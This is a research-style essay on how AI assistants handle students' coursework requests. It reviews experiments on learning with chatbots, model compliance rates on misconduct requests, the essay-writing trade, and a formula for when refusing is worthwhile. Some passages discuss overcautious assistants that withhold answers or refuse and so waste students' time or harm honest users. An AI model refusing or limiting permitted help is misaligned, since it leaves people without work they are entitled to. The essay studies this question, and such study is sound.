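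*EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing coursework. It tested 14 models with English and Chinese prompts containing harmful requests from students, including ghostwriting, plagiarism and cheating during exams. The models complied more often on academic misconduct than on any other subject. However, the prompts were designed to push the models to help, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how a current assistant responds to an ordinary student.

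Jiang and colleagues also found that Chinese and Western models refused in different ways, but this difference relates to the company's location rather than the student's. Researchers don't appear to have published a test comparing how assistants treat the same coursework request from different countries or in different languages.

An assistant is also unlikely to refuse a student who doesn't mention a dishonest purpose. *Argus* (2026) reports that 45% of students in one programming course showed patterns consistent with AI-assisted work, while the same method flagged very little in 2022. Some of that help may have been allowed, but refusals evidently didn't prevent it.

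### When the assistant gives answers

The best-known experiment on AI and learning involved nearly a thousand maths students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023 (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes four 90-minute sessions, each beginning with a normal lesson. Students then practised with their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a tutor version that gave hints. Finally, everyone took an exam on similar problems without books or AI.

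| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

Most students who used the ordinary chatbot simply asked it for the answer. They thought they had learned as much as their classmates, so they couldn't have made an informed choice about whether to keep using it this way.

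The tutor version prevented the loss but didn't improve exam results. It also made practice scores a worse guide to ability. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought these students were far ahead of the group without AI, though no student had broken a rule.

The 17% figure may not apply to current models. The ordinary chatbot was right only 51% of the time. The researchers gave the tutor version the correct solutions, so hints weren't the only difference between the two. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school maths. Students might learn more from its correct solutions, or they might copy them with even less thought.

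In a November 2026 review for Stanford, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that 52 of the 1,686 papers they collected on AI in education met their standard for strong causal evidence. They conclude that AI is more likely to support learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use consistently improves learning.

In one of these studies, Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it reported spending 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the others, but did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. A student with a job might reasonably accept learning less to save time on one presentation, but probably not for a whole degree.

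In another study, 211 American undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it. Students with AI scored higher on a knowledge test than those without it, immediately and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who mainly asked for explanations than among those who mainly had AI draft the essay. This last comparison is weaker evidence because the students chose how to use AI, and the more motivated ones may have chosen explanations.

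### Hints and study modes

The evidence is mixed on whether giving students hints is better for their learning than producing work for them. Walker and colleagues describe a trial of ChatGPT's study mode with 90 tenth-graders in Taiwan. Students who used it scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than students who received either feedback from classmates or no extra help.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a larger trial of the company's own study mode, Guided Learning, with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes were asked to use Guided Learning in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the other classes, roughly enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were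 already good at maths gained more.

Neither trial compared a study mode with an ordinary chatbot, so the trials don't show that holding back answers caused the gains. The teachers in Sierra Leone also set learning objectives, had students work in pairs and led class discussions. Only 5% of the conversations there focused on getting direct answers, whereas in Turkey most students with the ordinary chatbot asked for them. The teachers' planning may explain this difference as much as the software does.

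Holding back answers can make help worse. In a trial that Walker and colleagues describe, 199 American college students learned more when a chatbot immediately gave them the correct answer and an explanation than when it began with encouragement and hints. An assistant that gives only hints to a student who wants to learn may therefore waste the student's time. The explanation may matter more than when the answer comes.

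### Where refused students go

In these experiments, the researchers or teachers decided which tool students had. A student at home who gets hints instead of an essay can open another chatbot, pay a human writer, ask a friend, or do the work. Nobody seems to have measured how many choose each option.

Another chatbot is the easiest substitute, and models differ a lot in what they refuse. Meguimtsop and Acuna found that, of the requests each model had identified as misconduct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% and GPT-4o with 72.5%. *How Software Engineering Students Use LLMs to Write Research Papers* (2026) analysed 146 students' disclosures of AI use. Most relied mainly on ChatGPT, but some combined it with other models for different tasks. They weren't necessarily avoiding refusals, but students like these would know of other models to try if one refused.

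The essay trade gives some indirect evidence about human writers. In March 2023, experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Essay mills ‘under threat from rise of ChatGPT’* thought chatbots might threaten essay businesses far more than legislation had. Jacobs's *AI put 40,000 Kenyan essay-writers out of business* summarises a New York Times report that the Kenyan trade crashed after ChatGPT's release. One writer, Teresios Bundi, worked his way through college by writing essays for American students, then opened an essay business in Nairobi that he has since closed. In Canada, a vice-provost told The Queen's Journal's *Ghostwritten and paid in full* that students who once relied on essay businesses were turning to ChatGPT. Chegg's loss of most of its Australian subscribers fits this pattern.

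But the trade has not disappeared. In September 2025, Prime Business Africa reported a documentary's estimate that 40,000 people in Nairobi were earning a living from academic ghostwriting. Jacobs gives the same number for all of Kenya at the trade's peak, so at least one figure is probably out of date or a guess. Cardiff Journalism's *Essay mills preying on vulnerable students three years after ban* describes sellers who still approach students in the UK through social media.

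Some students evidently use a chatbot as a substitute for a hired writer, at least when the chatbot is cheaper. They might not all return to hired writers if chatbots refused, and many students who use AI would never have paid for an essay. If one assistant refuses, most determined students will probably use another. If all the major assistants refused, some students would pay a writer and others would do their own work.

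Substitution changes when a refusal is worthwhile. If a share s of the refused rule-breakers get the same help elsewhere, the probability p that helping breaks a rule has to be higher before refusing is better:

p > C / (H(1 − s) + C)

If helping a rule-breaker is again four times as bad as refusing an honest user (H = 4 and C = 1), the threshold is 0.2 if nobody goes elsewhere, 0.33 if half do, and 0.71 if nine in ten do. This seems to favour helping in all but the clearest cases.

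However, honest users can switch too. If the same share of them get help elsewhere and lose nothing by it, C falls in the same proportion as the harm prevented, and the threshold returns to 0.2. In that case, substitution is mainly a reason to expect any single assistant's policy to have little effect, rather than a reason to help. Nor does it rebut the argument from complicity.

### Changing the assessment

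Teachers who change how they assess students don't need to know which chatbot those students use. The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022* reports an MIT committee's August 2026 finding that AI can answer almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum. A good mark for unsupervised writing is therefore weak evidence of what a student can do alone.

Supervised tests can reveal gaps in learning that homework marks hide, as the exam in Turkey and the surprise test in Brazil did. In the United States, researchers analysed 3.2 million interactions with an online maths platform, comparing problems that students could easily paste into a chatbot with graph-based problems that were harder to paste. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the easily pasted problems when unsupervised. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer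 on those problems fell by about 25% relative to the graph-based ones. One of the researchers told FutureEd that the same thing might be happening in writing and science.

These studies don't show that replacing coursework with exams would make students learn more or cheat less. The survey of 21 countries found that students also cheat in exams. Supervised writing can't test whether someone can plan and revise a long piece of research.

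Universities can add an oral examination, though it doesn't prove who wrote the work, and none of the studies above tested it. Examining 300 students for 15 minutes each takes 75 hours, so this may not be feasible at a university with few staff, even if it works at a rich one.

Disclosure rules take much less effort. The software engineering students most often said they had used AI to improve their writing and presentation, while smaller groups mentioned ideas or research methods. A few said they had not used AI. Their instructors learned things the papers alone would not have shown. But a student who has broken a rule has a reason to leave that out, so disclosure works best for honest students who are unsure what is allowed.

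Asking students how they used software could also protect them from false accusations. An educator interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) described a student whose work a detector had rated 98% AI-generated. The student said she had written it in Chinese, translated it with Google Translate and corrected it with Grammarly. If the assignment had included a question about software use, she could have explained this before anyone suspected her. The teacher would still have had to decide whether translation was allowed.

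### Who is best placed to enforce a norm

Assessors usually have the most information and control. They can set the rule, watch students work, ask them about it and decide whether a breach was deliberate. Most of the educators in *Don't Forget the Teachers* were confident that they could limit cheating through their teaching and their relationships with students. They may be overconfident, since practice scores in Turkey were a misleading measure of what students had learned. But they can check what students have learned, which an assistant can't do from a single message.

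Some assessors don't enforce the rules, and many students in Farahat's survey said their teachers had even helped them cheat. An assistant that left everything to the teacher would do nothing for honest students in such a class, but refusing to help their classmates wouldn't do much for them either if the teacher gave out the answers. A university or examination board can assign the assessment to someone else.

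AI companies can enforce a norm most effectively when they act together on something easy to identify, as Chinese companies did during the national entrance exam, but they can rarely do this with coursework.

### One standard, local norms or the user's judgment

The learning experiments partly support letting the user decide. AI helped some students learn, and withholding answers sometimes made things worse. But the Turkish students misjudged what they were losing, so an assistant that respects a student's choice should tell them that getting answers during practice can lower later exam scores. It should also offer explanations by default, because a finished answer alone may teach very little.

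The most encouraging result for local norms is that a short operator instruction can change what a model refuses without turning away many honest users. The Turkish tutor version similarly shows that teachers can shape an assistant to suit a course. Both depend on students using the tool they were given, which a school can arrange in a classroom but not at home. A university that wants students to follow its collaboration rule therefore needs to put it on the assignment sheet as well as in the assistant's instructions.

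The results weaken the practical case for one standard everywhere, because a single company can't protect the value of degrees while its competitors' chatbots write the essays. The moral case is largely unaffected. Models refuse most reliably when a request openly states the misconduct, and a thin standard against knowingly helping someone mislead an assessor requires little more than that. But a refusal may hurt the wrong person. If an assistant turns down the freelance writer in Nairobi, the writer may lose the fee, while the client in Melbourne can ask another chatbot for the essay.
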